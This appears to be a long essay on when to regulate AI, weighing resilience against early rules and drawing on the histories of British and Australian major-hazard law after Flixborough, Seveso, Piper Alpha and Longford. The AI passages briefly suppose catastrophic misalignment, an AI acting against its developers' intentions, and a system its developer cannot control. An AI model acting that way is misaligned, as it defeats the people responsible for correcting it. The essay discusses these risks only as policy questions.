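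Rules can also cause deaths by delaying things that save lives. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. The people who would be alive if more cars drove themselves can't be identified, unlike those killed by self-driving cars. Security teams use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, so limiting access to AI could weaken their defences. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated regulation mainly as an obstacle to American leadership in AI, though it also called for testing frontier models for national-security risks.

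Narayanan and Kapoor also object to rules that rest on estimates of catastrophe, because they think a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions and does enormous damage, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that more research could show whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. For AI, forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

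The asteroid comparison is incomplete because AI companies keep building stronger systems while researchers study the current ones, whereas astronomers did not bring the asteroid any closer by measuring it. Studying first and deciding later becomes less attractive the more the danger grows during the study.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government action extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet, puts the burden on people who did not directly cause it, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features an action has, the stronger the justification it needs. Britain's chemical regulations have only the first of these features, because they put the duties on the operator whose plant might explode and came through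 ordinary legislation. An AI safety law that went through Congress or Parliament and made companies answer for their own systems' behaviour would be much less extraordinary by this standard than an emergency order against releasing a model that criminals might misuse.

Resilience also needs a competent government to provide money and coordination for hospitals, power grids, small agencies and the firms that sell synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government's record on this has been "underwhelming", even on measures that both sides support. They warn that if policymakers do not invest in resilience, events may force them into more onerous and less effective restrictions. In practice, then, the choice may often be between an early rule and little action of any kind.

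Positions on early regulation do not depend only on beliefs about how powerful AI will be. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. But it accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

### When waiting costs less

An example with invented numbers makes some of the disagreement easier to see. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system has a dangerous flaw that nobody can detect until it does harm. If the flaw exists, the harm costs £20 billion in the first year and continues until the government corrects it. An early rule costs £6 billion, including the benefits people give up, and halves any harm.

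The expected cost is 10% of the total harm if regulators wait, and £6 billion plus 5% of the total harm under the early rule.

| | Government corrects the flaw in one year | Government takes five years |
|---|---|---|
| Harm stays at £20 billion a year | Waiting: £2 billion. Early rule: £7 billion | Waiting: £10 billion. Early rule: £11 billion |
| Harm doubles every year | Waiting: £2 billion. Early rule: £7 billion | Waiting: £62 billion. Early rule: £37 billion |

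Waiting leads to smaller losses in three of the four cases. The early rule does better only when the harm grows and the government is slow to correct it. Assuming a five-year delay isn't pessimistic, given how long American chemical law took to change after Bhopal.

The result also depends on how good the early rule is. If the people who write it misjudge the danger, as Wildavsky warned they might, and it prevents only a tenth of the harm, its expected cost in the worst case rises to £61.8 billion, which is no real improvement on waiting.

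Suppose instead that the government spends £1 billion now on incident reporting, trained inspectors and draft legislation, and can then correct a growing harm in two years rather than five. The expected cost falls to £7 billion (£1 billion plus 10% of £60 billion), far below either alternative. *Radical Optionality* argues for something close to this. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 456*, attributes the idea to researchers with the Institute for Law & AI and describes it as giving governments tools they may need if powerful AI begins to disrupt the world. The proposal assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, and that there will be some government oversight sooner or later. The £7 billion estimate also assumes that the government has time to use its tools.

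That assumption fails if the disaster is unrecoverable, because no correction can follow it. In the mildest case above, waiting beat the early rule by £5 billion. But that case left out the small chance of a catastrophe costing £1,000 trillion, more than ten years of the world's economic output. If the early rule would halve that chance, it is worth having when the chance exceeds 1 in 100,000, and most people who worry about AI would probably put it higher than that.

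Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully here, because the answer now depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. If the loss were infinite, any chance of it would justify any rule that reduced that chance. The calculation also assumes that the rule makes a catastrophe less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think some restrictions would make one more likely by concentrating control of AI and weakening defenders. If so, the same calculation counts just as heavily against the rule, and assuming a bigger catastrophe does not help determine whether the rule would raise or lower the risk.

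### How positions moved during 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still favour resilience over restricting access to models, but they have become more explicit about what would change their minds. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. This is largely consistent with the 2025 essay, which had already advised policymakers to be ready to change course. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation that will test for such self-improvement. In its first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

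Kapoor and Narayanan have also become more willing to accept some measures aimed at AI companies. In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they wrote that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also sound more worried about governments' readiness. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, published by the World Bank, described preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track", but the November statement calls resilience the most neglected defence and says it must become central.

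Russell's recommendations have changed less than his sense of urgency. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his accusation against technology executives in February, and by mid-year he thought that AI had crossed a threshold researchers had long feared. He also pointed to a change among the companies. According to Gardels, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did. Russell took this as a signal to governments to arrange an agreement or impose one. If he is right, the firms are less united in their opposition than the disaster-first view supposes.

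The American government has also moved a little. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a hostile opinion piece, by March 2026 President Trump was accepting some regulation on matters such as child safety and electricity prices while trying to override state AI laws. None of that deals with catastrophic failures.

### The factual questions that divide the two sides

Some of the disagreement is about liberty and how far to trust governments, which no evidence will settle. The rest comes down to questions of fact:

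1. Could the first serious AI disaster be unrecoverable, and how soon? The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about the chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Both think even the lower figure calls for a serious plan.
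2. Will smaller harms come first, and will people recognise AI as the cause? Wildavsky's trial and error needs both. Elmore expects confusion by default.
3. How quickly can a government correct a mistake once it is visible? In the worked example, the difference between one year and five decided the outcome whenever the harm was growing.
4. Can people who have not yet seen an accident write a rule that addresses the right danger? The industrial record can help here, because some drafts and some working regimes predate the accidents that tested them.
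5. Do restrictions on powerful models hinder attackers more than defenders? Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months at most. If that is right, restrictions buy little time against misuse. They could still matter for a system that its own developer cannot control.
6. If governments decline to regulate, will they pay for resilience instead? Waiting looks much worse if they do neither.

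## Flixborough and Seveso: how much was ready before the accidents

Part of Britain's chemical safety regime was in preparation before the Flixborough works exploded on 1 June 1974. The Bill that became the Health and Safety at Work Act about two months later followed a 1972 report and was already before Parliament at the time of the explosion. The rules specifically for major hazards came much later, in 1982 and 1984, after a second disaster at Seveso. Whether Flixborough created the regime or only prompted the adoption of one already in preparation therefore depends on the part of the regime in question.

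### Warnings and failed reforms, 1967–72

In his annual report for 1967, the Chief Inspector of Factories wrote that manufacturers were storing dangerous materials in quantities "often measured in thousands of tons". *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, which Barrell wrote as an HSE official in December 1984, describes this as the first warning in Britain about the danger of large chemical plants to the public. The Chief Inspector asked for little. Precautions could cost many thousands of pounds, and he thought his inspectors' advice had to allow for "the often extreme remoteness of the risk".

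Most of the accidents that worried the inspectors had happened abroad. At Feyzin in France in 1966, for example, gas escaped from a propane tank, drifted to a road and ignited, killing at least 15 people. By 1972 the Chief Inspector took a firmer line, writing in the annual report that "we can no longer afford to take a chance in many plants" and that somebody would have to calculate in detail what was likely to go wrong.

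The government was trying to reform safety law during the same years, but for other reasons. Sirrs, in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, a history based on government archives, found that ministers in 1967 mainly wanted to tidy up an Act that was long, confusing and in places left over from the nineteenth century. Their proposals of December 1967 did not cover the public at all. Consultation with unions and employers made no progress, and in January 1969 a cabinet committee ruled out a comprehensive bill for the next session of Parliament. In May 1970 the employment minister, Barbara Castle, referred the subject to an independent committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board. She told her colleagues that if the committee recommended a real break with the old system, its support would give the government leverage.

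Castle also asked the committee to consider dangers to the public, which Sirrs links to two earlier accidents. In 1964 a construction crane at Brent Cross in London fell on a passing coach and killed seven passengers. In 1966 a coal-mine spoil heap collapsed on the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them schoolchildren. No miner died at Aberfan, so the law did not require the colliery manager to report any of the deaths. After Brent Cross, an official inquiry recommended extending the Factories Act to protect the public, but the government did nothing. After Aberfan, Parliament passed an Act about spoil heaps. The reform that produced the 1974 Act therefore followed disasters, although none had yet happened at a British chemical plant.

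### What the Robens committee proposed

The Robens committee published its report in July 1972. Payne (2018) reprints it in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, a lawyer's submission to an Australian parliamentary committee. The committee argued that Britain had too much detailed safety law and that industry should do more to regulate itself, but it wanted more law on large-scale hazards. It had learned of sites that held so much explosive or flammable material that any loss of control could be disastrous. During its inquiry, a fire at a depot in a built-up part of London threw burning gas containers at nearby houses.

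Planning permission offered some control over where such sites went, but a company could often increase its storage, or replace a harmless process with a dangerous one, without applying for permission. In most cases it did not have to tell the Factory Inspectorate either. Many councils lacked the expertise to recognise a dangerous application, and some depended on the applicant for jobs.

Early in 1972 the Department of the Environment had sent councils a circular listing dangerous substances, with quantities above which they should consult the factory inspectors before granting permission. This was only advice. Robens and his colleagues wanted a legal duty to consult in doubtful cases, and they did not think planning control could ever be the main defence. For that they proposed:

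- an enabling law, with powers to require licences for sites such as bulk chemical stores;
- a national authority to replace the separate inspectorates;
- a special unit within the authority for major hazards, with its first staff coming from the Explosives Inspectorate and the chemical branch of the Factory Inspectorate;
- a standing advisory committee on explosive and flammable substances.

They wanted licensing only for the most dangerous work. Licensing takes a lot of staff, and they worried that companies would come to see safety as the licensing authority's job. Under a licence, the regulator writes the conditions, and the operator does not necessarily have to argue that the plant is safe, as it would in a safety case.

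Both main parties broadly supported the report, but it took nearly two years to become a bill. Sirrs attributes much of the delay to government departments that did not want to lose their inspectorates.

### What failed, and why the law missed it

The Nypro works at Flixborough made a raw material for nylon. From 1972 it passed cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, through a row of six reactors under pressure at 155°C. At normal pressure cyclohexane boils well below that temperature, so a large leak would quickly produce a cloud of flammable vapour.

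In late March 1974 staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and joined the ones on either side with a temporary 20-inch pipe. *Flixborough* (Turney, 2014), a retrospective in a chemical engineers' safety journal, explains that the two openings were at different heights, so the pipe had a bend in it, and the pressure inside exerted a turning force on it. The flexible metal bellows at each end could not safely take sideways force, and the scaffolding underneath was far too weak to hold the pipe still. Nobody worked out these forces or pressure-tested the pipe. The works engineer had left early in the year, and nobody remaining on the site was qualified to see the problem.

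The plant ran with this pipe for about two months. On 1 June, during a restart, the pipe gave way and the vapour cloud exploded. The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official court of inquiry, records that 18 of the 28 dead were in the control room, which stood close to the reactors. Many more people would have been on the site if the explosion had not happened on a Saturday. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* still mentions a rival theory that a fire on a smaller pipe came first. The court examined that theory at length and compared its likelihood to that of balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another.

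Several laws applied to the site, but none dealt with this danger. Under an Act of 1928, the local authority was supposed to license stores of petroleum and similar liquids. Nypro was storing about 434,000 gallons of flammable liquids but had licences for only 8,500. The court thought this licensing system useless, though the unlicensed storage played no part in the disaster. The cyclohexane escaped from the process itself. Harold Walker, a junior employment minister, told the House of Commons in May 1975 that he was "astonished" to learn that no regulations covered pressurised processes of this kind, according to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament. The planning circular came too late, because Nypro finished building the cyclohexane section in the year the government issued it. Factory inspectors had given the company some advice about explosions, and at their suggestion it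 had fitted shatterproof windows in the control room.

The Robens proposals might not have prevented the explosion even if they had been in force. The court concluded that the plant was well designed and that the modification destroyed its integrity, so an official reading a licence application in 1973 would have seen a sound plant. To catch the temporary pipe, the law would have had to control modifications, and either the company would have had to obey it or an inspector would have had to visit during the two months the pipe was in use. A licensing authority might have objected to the control room's location, although this followed accepted practice.

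Some companies already knew more about preventing accidents than the law required. By 1974 the chemical company ICI routinely used a systematic method for finding hazards in new designs. Days before the Flixborough explosion, engineers at the first international symposium on loss prevention heard a paper about a vapour-cloud explosion at a Shell refinery in Rotterdam in 1968. Turney thinks that a formal system for checking modifications, together with sound design, would almost certainly have prevented the Flixborough accident.

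### From the explosion to the first rules

Michael Foot, the employment secretary, announced the government's response on 27 June 1974. According to Hansard (1974), he set up a court of inquiry to find the cause and promised a separate committee of experts on major hazards. He also created an organisation for major hazards within his own department, and planned to staff it from the Explosives Inspectorate and the Factory Inspectorate. Foot could offer a fairly complete plan within four weeks of the accident because much of it came from the Robens Report, written two years earlier, which he credited by name.

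Bob Cryer, a Labour MP, told Foot that some members thought the Bill would not prevent another Flixborough. Foot answered that he would take their criticisms into account when drawing up regulations "within the next few months". The first regulations specifically on major hazards came eight years later.

The new institutions also took time to start. The Health and Safety Commission, which set policy, was due to begin work in October 1974. HSE followed on 1 January 1975, and the Act came fully into force on 1 April. Two HSE officials, Allison in a 1995 address and Williams in the 1992 paper *Major Hazards*, mistakenly put HSE's founding before Flixborough, which makes Britain look better prepared than it was. Foot had hoped to have the expert committee at work within four to six weeks, but its terms of reference appeared only on 4 November, according to Hansard (1974), and it began work in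 January 1975.

This committee, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, set out a three-part strategy in its first report in 1976:

1. Identification. Operators would notify the authorities of any site holding more than a set quantity of a listed substance.
2. Prevention and control. Operators would assess what could go wrong and use the results to choose their precautions.
3. Mitigation. Planners would keep homes away from dangerous sites, and operators and local authorities would prepare for emergencies and warn the public.

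The notification regulations of 1982 put the first part into effect, and operators of about 1,750 sites had notified HSE by the end of 1984. HSE planned a second set of regulations for the most hazardous sites, those with at least ten times the notification quantity. Their operators would have had to survey their hazards and precautions in detail and send HSE the results, an early version of a safety case. Britain never enacted this second set because the European Community was by then preparing a law.

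### Seveso and the European directive

The release at Seveso in July 1976 killed nobody outright, although more than 70,000 animals died. Europe had already had deadlier accidents at chemical plants in Feyzin, Flixborough and Beek in the Netherlands, where an explosion killed 14 people in 1975. Williams describes the European Commission as responding to a series of accidents, but the resulting law, Directive 82/501/EEC of 1982, took Seveso's name.

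The directive required member states to regulate sites according to the quantity of dangerous substances they held. Britain implemented it through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984. These introduced the safety reports, emergency plans and information for neighbours that the 2015 Regulations still require for the most hazardous sites. Much of this concerned people and places outside the site, unlike most of the law HSE enforced.

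Barrell, Williams and Myers (2022, in *Reflections on Robens*) all credit the British committee with shaping the directive. All three worked for HSE, so they may be generous to it. But the committee had published its strategy six years before the directive, and the directive's safety report was close to the survey that HSE had been planning, so Britain probably supplied much of the approach. It probably supplied less of the text. Williams reports that Britain spent years pressing for a rewrite because it considered the directive badly and confusingly worded, with annexes that were too complex and some thresholds at the wrong level.

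Waiting for the Seveso directive may even have delayed British action for a while. The Labour MP John Prescott complained of this in the Commons in February 1985, according to Hansard. He also said that coverage had shrunk from about 5,000 sites in the committee's first report to 1,600 under the 1982 rules and 250 under the new ones, and that Flixborough itself would not have been among the 250. His criticism was partly unfair, because the 1982 rules remained in force and a lighter duty to show on request that hazards were under control applied to many more than 250 sites. But he was right that few operators would have to write a safety report soon, since those with existing sites had until July 1989.

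But the directive obliged a reluctant government to act. Myers writes that the replacement of old safety law slowed after the Conservatives took office in 1979, and by Prescott's figures the number of HSE inspectors fell from 964 that year to 824 in 1984. Without Seveso, Britain might have had hazard surveys a little earlier, or ministers might have left them in draft. Some other member states had no comparable plans, and Williams notes that some failed to implement the directive even after adopting it.

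The 1984 Regulations are dated 4 December, within two days of the leak at Bhopal, but they had been in preparation for years, so the leak did not prompt them. Bhopal did lead the Community to revise some of the directive's thresholds in 1987. A second amendment in 1988 greatly extended the rules on storage, after a 1986 fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse in Switzerland showed how severely stored chemicals could pollute.

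Neither of those accidents happened inside the Community, although Prescott mentioned a factory in Grimsby that used the same chemicals as the Bhopal plant. Britain had already had its own warning about storage. On 14 December 1984 a warehouse in Sheffield containing about 70 tonnes of chemicals caught fire and burned for six days. About 100 firefighters became ill, and 31 schools closed because of asbestos from the fire. In the February debate, Richard Caborn, a Sheffield MP, quoted the local fire chief as saying that the building and its contents had broken no existing law. Caborn complained that the new regulations would not cover such a warehouse either, and the minister promised to write to him. The Community changed its rules on storage only after the Sandoz fire.

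### Which parts would have come anyway

The record before 1 June 1974 allows each part of the regime to be assessed separately. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened without Flixborough and Seveso.

| Part of the regime | Position before Flixborough | Would it have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| General safety Act and a single regulator | Bill before Parliament | Almost certainly, at about the same time |
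| Legal protection for the public | In the Robens proposals, after Brent Cross and Aberfan | Almost certainly |
| Power to license dangerous sites | In the Robens proposals | Very likely, though ministers might not have used it |
| Major-hazards unit and expert committee | In the Robens proposals | Probably, but later |
| Notification above set quantities | A list for councils in the 1972 circular; no general duty on operators | Probably, but later |
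| Safety report | An inspector's remark about detailed calculations; no known draft | Doubtful |
| Emergency plans and information for neighbours | Local arrangements in places such as Teesside | Doubtful as a national duty |

The Act is the clearest case of a measure that was ready before the accident. Both parties supported it, and its main ideas were already two years old. Flixborough may have discouraged delay, but nothing suggests that the Act was about to fail. The disaster seems to have had more effect on how people used existing controls. Barrell dates the first significant number of planning consultations with HSE to 1976, four years after the circular advised councils to consult.

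The safety report is the part of the regime that owes most to the accidents. The Robens committee had thought mainly of licences, and the safety case entered British policy through the committee that Foot set up after Flixborough. It might have emerged without an accident, since companies like ICI were already doing similar studies voluntarily, but a legal duty to send the results to a regulator would have been a much larger step.

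The Robens committee also recommended controls on toxic substances and noise, under the same Act and regulator, and their timing gives a rough idea of how long regulation took without a defining disaster. Myers reports that general regulations on hazardous substances came in 1988 and on noise in 1989, four or five years after the safety-report rules. This suggests that the accidents brought the major-hazard rules forward by a few years. The evidence is weak, because European negotiations affected the timing of several of these rules, and regulations on lead came in 1980, before any on major hazards.

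Robens and his colleagues also wanted companies to publish their accident figures in their annual reports, and the 1974 Act gave ministers the power to require it. No minister ever used the power, and Parliament repealed it in 1985. The power to control major hazards could have been left unused and repealed too.

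## Piper Alpha and Longford: rules that existed but did not apply

From 1984, British law required the most hazardous chemical plants to write safety reports. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, its operator had no such duty because those rules did not apply offshore. Esso had no such duty at Longford in 1998 either, although Australia had published a full set of rules for plants like it two years earlier. In both cases, a suitable regime had already been designed and the government only had to adopt it. The Australian states are also useful to compare, since the same rules were available to all of them and only one had the disaster.

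### British offshore law before 1988

Britain's first offshore safety law also followed a disaster. On 27 December 1965 the drilling barge *Sea Gem*, which had found Britain's first North Sea gas a few months earlier, collapsed and sank, killing 13 men. The government then controlled offshore safety mainly through the oil companies' licences, which required them to follow an industry code. The official inquiry noted in 1967 that the only real penalty was revoking the licence, which is hardly usable for an ordinary breach. It recommended a statutory code, and Parliament passed the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act in 1971.

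The regulations under this Act were prescriptive: they specified what equipment operators had to have and what procedures they had to follow. Allison compares them to shipping law. He explains that until the late 1980s the worst accidents on installations in British waters had structural causes, so the government concentrated on certifying structures and requiring specific hardware. An operator could comply fully without working out what would happen if a gas pipeline burst under the platform.

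The Robens reforms had partly reached the offshore industry, so Allison slightly overstated the case when he also told his audience that they had not. Ministers extended the 1974 Act to offshore installations in 1977, but left enforcement there to the Department of Energy rather than HSE, and the department kept its detailed regulations. The department had engineers who understood drilling, but it was also responsible for getting the oil out at a time when Britain badly wanted the revenue.

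A committee under J. H. Burgoyne, a specialist in fires and explosions, reviewed the arrangement and reported in 1980. It recommended the Robens approach, in which regulations set objectives and guidance gives the detail, and it wanted a single agency in charge. Most members thought the Department of Energy could do the job if the government strengthened it, but the two trade union members dissented and asked for HSE. The government left the department in charge, and most of the detailed rules were still in place eight years later.

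Norway regulated many of the same companies in the same sea. In March 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating rig that housed workers, lost a leg and capsized, killing 123 people. Over the next few years Norway moved to what it called internal control. Operators had to run a management system that kept them within the law, and the regulator audited the system rather than looking for individual faults. From 1981 they also had to evaluate the risks of a new platform while designing it. In 1985 Norway gave its petroleum directorate the leading role in offshore safety. The *Kielland* accident probably sped up the move to internal control more than it caused it, because the directorate had begun moving that way shortly before. A blowout on the Bravo platform in 1977, which killed nobody, had already worried the Norwegians.

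### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked past a temporary cover and exploded. The firewater pumps did not start, because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers in the water. Neighbouring platforms kept producing into pipelines connected to Piper. About twenty minutes after the first explosion a high-pressure gas pipeline burst, and after that nobody could have fought the fire. Many of the 167 dead had waited for rescue in the accommodation block, which filled with smoke.

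Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, published the report of the public inquiry in November 1990. Allison dates it to October 1989, but the inquiry was still hearing evidence then. Cullen found that Occidental, the operator, had not enforced its own system for controlling maintenance work. He criticised the regulator almost as strongly. A government inspector had visited the platform in June 1988, the month before the disaster, and Cullen judged such inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety management.

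He criticised the law itself as well as the shortage of inspectors. In a passage that Allison quotes, he warned that detailed rules carry the danger "that compliance takes precedence over wider safety considerations". His main recommendation was a safety case for every installation, similar to the onshore reports. He also wanted HSE to take over from the Department of Energy, as the dissenting members of the Burgoyne committee had asked ten years earlier. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

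A safety case might well have made a difference. Before the disaster, Occidental had an internal report warning that a fire fed by a large store of gas could destroy the platform's structure within minutes. Its managers thought such a fire too unlikely to act on. They might have said the same in a safety case, but to a regulator who could have disagreed.

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992 required safety cases to be accepted, and they covered more than the kind of accident that had prompted them. Operators had to consider structural failure, loss of stability, ship collisions, helicopter crashes and diving accidents as well as fire and explosion. They submitted 216 safety cases by the November 1993 deadline. According to Allison, HSE then replaced more than 80% of the old prescriptive legislation.

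This is good evidence for the disaster-first view, since ministers had a British model, a Norwegian one and the advice of their own committee, and did not act until 167 men had died. But the British model was still new. The first safety reports from existing chemical plants were not due until a year after Piper Alpha, so in July 1988 a cautious official could still have said that Britain should see how the reports worked on land before requiring them at sea. The failure to act on Burgoyne's advice about setting objectives is harder to excuse, because ministers had had it for eight years.

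### Where the Australian standard came from

Australia applied the lesson of Piper Alpha to its offshore industry without having had an offshore disaster of its own. The Australian Department of Industry's *Better practice and the effectiveness of NOPSA* (2009) lists federal regulations from 1996 on managing safety at offshore facilities. According to the engineering firm Worley, Australia required safety cases only offshore after Piper Alpha and did not extend the requirement to onshore plants until after Longford.

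The states were mainly responsible for onshore safety. The federal government could propose rules through the National Occupational Health and Safety Commission (NOHSC), which included governments, employers and unions. A NOHSC standard was only advice until a state made it law. NOHSC agreed in mid-1991 to write a standard for major hazard facilities and declared it in September 1996.

NOHSC's *Control of Major Hazard Facilities* (2002), the second edition of the standard, cites four accidents as showing the need for it: a chemical plant fire at Seven Hills, Sydney, in December 1989; a large gas fire at St Peters, Sydney, in April 1990; a fire in chemical storage tanks at Coode Island, Melbourne, in August 1991; and Longford. Longford happened two years after the first edition came out, so it did not prompt the standard, though the second edition read alone might suggest that it did. Even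 Coode Island came slightly too late to explain NOHSC's decision to start work, though it may have helped to keep the work going.

The two Sydney fires may have helped prompt the standard, but most of its content came from foreign law. According to NOHSC's progress report *Major Hazard Facilities* (2003), the expert group that wrote the standard drew on European and British practice, the ILO, and draft legislation from New South Wales and Victoria. The threshold quantities came from Britain and Europe. So the two most populous states had already drafted legislation before 1996, but neither had enacted it.

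The finished standard left the states little to work out for themselves. Its requirements for operators on notification, hazard assessment and safety reports were much like Britain's. NOHSC's *National Code of Practice for the Control of Major Hazard Facilities* (1996) explained how to comply, with worked examples, criteria for reporting near misses and a timetable. NOHSC later admitted that the standard was weaker than British law in some respects, and it listed inspection and enforcement among the issues for a revision. But it thought getting the states to adopt the existing text mattered more than improving it.

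### Longford and the Royal Commission

Longford processed gas from the Bass Strait fields and supplied most of Victoria. On 25 September 1998, pumps that circulated hot oil through one of its three gas plants stopped, while cold liquid kept flowing. A heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to far below freezing, which made its steel brittle. Nobody on the shift knew this was dangerous. When workers got the hot oil flowing again, the exchanger fractured, killing two men, and the escaping vapour caught fire. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford gas explosion* puts the losses at about A$1.3 billion.

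The state government appointed a Royal Commission, which reported in 1999. It concluded that if the law had required Esso to submit a safety case for Longford, Esso would probably have identified the hazards that caused the accident. A hazard and operability study, in which a team examines what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure in a plant went wrong, would have found them too. Esso had planned one for this plant but never carried it out. NOHSC understood the Commission to mean that the accident could have been avoided if the law had required a safety case and Esso had complied.

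That conclusion is plausible, though identifying a hazard is not the same as controlling it. Esso's conduct offshore is better evidence. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), which blamed the state government for the disaster, cited a remark in the Commission's report that Esso had adopted certain national safety procedures at its offshore facilities, which came under federal jurisdiction, but not at its onshore ones, which handled the same gas.

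Timing is a bigger problem for the counterfactual. When Victoria eventually legislated, it gave operators two years to submit a safety case and its regulator another six to twelve months to decide on it. If the state had started that timetable on the day NOHSC declared the standard, Esso's safety case would have been due in September 1998, the month of the explosion. Preparing it might still have revealed the danger. But to be sure that Longford had an approved safety case before the explosion, Victoria would have needed to enact its own draft some years earlier instead of waiting for the national standard.

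### What each state did

The NOHSC progress report states that no Australian jurisdiction had implemented the standard when Longford exploded. But according to the report's detailed entries, Western Australia's regulator had made the standard binding on operators in September 1997, a year before Longford, using an existing law on explosives and dangerous goods. A safety report became a condition of their licence to store dangerous goods.

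The regime was fairly thin. The regulator did not review operators' safety management systems in depth, and relied on outside consultants to write or audit the safety reports. But the regime had thresholds, a safety report and a licence, and no disaster in the state had prompted it. It is easy to overlook because it required no new law.

In May 2001 Australia's workplace safety ministers endorsed a plan to apply the standard nationwide, and every jurisdiction expected to have its law in place by mid-2003. By April 2003 only Victoria and Queensland had done so. The table also gives the later dates. The site numbers, and the 2009 dates for Tasmania and the Northern Territory, come from *The Price and Complications of Safety Compliance* (Glavan and Palaneeswaran, 2012).

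| Jurisdiction | Specific major-hazard rules | Sites, about 2012 | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | July 2000 | 41 | Longford; had a draft before 1996 |
| Queensland | Act passed May 2001, fully in force May 2002 | 32 | No disaster of its own |
| Federal workplaces | February 2007 | 40 | Advisory guidance from May 2000 |
| Western Australia | December 2007 to March 2008 | 26 | Licence conditions since September 1997 |
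| New South Wales | July 2008, in stages | 32 | Sydney fires of 1989 and 1990; had a draft before 1996 |
| Tasmania | 2009 | not given | Short of legal drafters in 2003 |
| Northern Territory | 2009 | 5 | Still reviewing its existing law in 2003 |
| South Australia | January 2013, with a new general safety law | 1 | Had a budget for legislation in 2003 |

Victoria moved first and fastest. In May 1999, before the Royal Commission had reported, the state's regulator was planning a new system, according to Green Left's *Lessons of the Longford gas explosion*. A union official told Green Left that the regulator should have to approve each safety case rather than just receive it. The regulations of July 2000 largely gave the unions what they wanted by requiring a licence.

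Cooke and Sheers (2003), writing from inside the regulator in *Safety Case Implementation*, said that after Longford the community and the government had the resolve to refuse a licence to any site that could not show it controlled its hazards. Many companies with good safety records were surprised by gaps in their own compliance. Of about 50 sites, 42 submitted safety cases by the June 2002 deadline. Most of the others had cut their stocks to get below the threshold, including a salvage company that decided recovering arsenic was not worth the cost of a safety case. Half of the remaining submissions needed extra time for assessment. The regulator had licensed the existing sites by the end of June 2003, according to *Post Licensing Oversight and Inspection of Major Hazard Facilities* (Cooke, Sinclair and Sheers, 2004).

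New South Wales is the most telling comparison because it had as many sites as Queensland, two of the fires that NOHSC cites and an early draft law, yet it took almost ten years after Longford to regulate. Its planning law already required a hazard analysis for new hazardous plants but did little about existing ones. The New South Wales Government's *Occupational Health and Safety Amendment (Major Hazard Facilities) Regulation 2008* (2008) made it an offence to run an unregistered site from April 2009, with provisional registration lasting up to three years or longer. According to Safety Solutions' *New regulation to make major hazard facilities safer*, the minister responsible said that the rules brought the state into line with the national standard, and also mentioned protecting sites against terrorists. By 2008 the attacks of September 2001 may have been a stronger motive for regulation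 than Longford was.

The federal government was nearly as slow with its own workplaces. It gave the standard legal force there in February 2007 (Australian Government, 2007), more than ten years after a federal body had declared it and asked the states to follow.

If the disaster-first view attributes delay to lobbying, it does not fit these states very well. NOHSC reported in 2003 that the main employers' organisation and the trade unions were both unhappy with the slow progress. The employers blamed the number of agencies involved, and the unions blamed governments for a lack of urgency. Glavan and Palaneeswaran attribute the delay to a lack of resources and low priority. They add that it hurt business, since companies put off investing in safety until they knew what the law would require. Nobody seems to have fought the standard very hard, but it was not a top priority for anyone outside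 Victoria, where the Longford explosion had happened.

### Why Queensland acted on another state's disaster

In its official notes to the *Dangerous Goods Safety Management Bill 2001* (2001), the Queensland Government cites the lesson of Longford and promises to implement all the Royal Commission's recommendations. Longford can't fully explain the bill, because every other state could read the same report.

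One difference was that the bill cost the government little and simplified regulation for industry. It needed five extra staff and about A$500,000 a year, which the emergency services department found by moving money from other programmes. Longford's losses were about 2,500 times that annual cost, though this excludes what companies had to spend. The bill also replaced three existing sets of regulations with one. On the day it passed, the Australian Institute of Petroleum praised it in *Safety Legislation Welcomed By Petroleum Industry* (2001) for cutting red tape and for letting companies use the same safety approach in several states. Victoria's new rules had made a shared approach more valuable, because an oil company that has to write a safety case for its refinery in one state has less reason to oppose the requirement in another, and some reason to want its competitors to face it too.

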